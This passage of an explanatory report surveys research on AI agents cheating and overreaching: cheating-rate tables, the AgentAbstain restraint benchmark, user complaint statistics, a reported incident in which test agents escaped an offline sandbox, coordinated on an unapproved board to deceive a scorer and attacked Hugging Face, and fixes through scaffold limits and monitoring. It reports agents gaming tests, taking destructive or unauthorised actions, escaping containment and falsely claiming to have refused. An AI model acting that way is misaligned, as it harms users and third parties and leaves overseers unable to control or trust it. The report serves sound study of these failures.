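| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences between models may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for that.

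All these developers train their models to use tools, so the spread in cheating rates suggests that agentic training doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. Rates also differ greatly among the three Gemini models, which come from the same company. The developers haven't disclosed enough to explain these differences, which could come from better-designed RL tasks, separate training against cheating, or enough skill to finish the scenarios honestly. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test than it does at work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and it pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI companies.

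A low score on these scenarios doesn't guarantee honesty elsewhere. On Kouremetis's cybersecurity tasks, 21 of the 22 models cheated under the ordinary prompt. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on such tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Actions beyond what the user allowed

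Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a test. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent had permission to delete files, but the request did not cover that file.

Users seem to complain about such overreach more than about cheating on tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.6% as unauthorised access and 6.0% as reward hacking, and some reports received several labels. The figures are a poor guide to how common each failure is, because nobody has verified the reports and a deleted folder is easier to notice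 than code that special-cases a test.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task has one change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or contradictory evidence, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), at most 25%.

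The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of task pairs correctly. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should not have acted, it took the forbidden action or delivered the result, then claimed to have refused.

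Missing information explains only some of these errors. In 74% of failures where the problem emerged during the run, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool result. Closed models also held back correctly more often than open-weight ones (62.4% against 53.1%). The two groups ran in different scaffolds, but moving four models to another scaffold did not remove this gap. Both findings suggest that the errors come partly from the models' decisions, which training could change.

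So far, training has not consistently changed how well models hold back when they should not act. Across model generations, Claude and Gemini improved at holding back by 13 and 22 points respectively. GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back, so skill at completing tasks doesn't seem to bring restraint automatically. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on tasks where it should not act than on tasks where it should.

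The most serious public case came from OpenAI's testing in the summer of 2026. Agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scoring program. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on July 21.

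Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR (2026) acknowledges that the data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that the transcripts were so long and numerous that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

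This incident had several causes that nobody has separated experimentally. The pursuit of a benchmark score fits what RL can teach, but the agents also needed the skill to break out and a sandbox with a weakness. The message board also let them share ideas, which Vaid's experiments suggest can spread cheating. A less capable agent with the same motive might only have submitted a false answer. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a UK safety evaluation also found agents powered by the two companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

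### What scaffold limits and checks can contain

Developers can prevent many of these failures by changing the environment, without retraining the model. In Thaman's experiments, simple changes to the environment reduced the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering task success. In one case, o3 had copied the answers from a file that wasn't mentioned in the task description. When Thaman removed access to the folder containing the file, o3 did the work without cheating.

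Permission limits can also stop an action after the model has made a bad decision. In *AgentAbstain*, three models tried to send a simulated payment of $5 million, and only the lack of money in the account prevented it. A spending limit or a human approval step would block such payments more dependably. For scaffolds with several agents, Vaid's results suggest that the scaffold should both reject a cheat and keep it out of the record that other agents read.

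Monitoring is another option. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, including 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogued incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so an agent that hid the evidence well would be missing from it.

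Limits work less well against wrong actions that the agent has permission to take. The agent that marked a case in the outdated register needed permission to edit registers. A scaffold could make every file read-only except the one the task concerned, but only if someone knew in advance which file that was. Listing every file that changed during the run takes less foresight, and would at least show the user that the agent had edited two registers instead of one.
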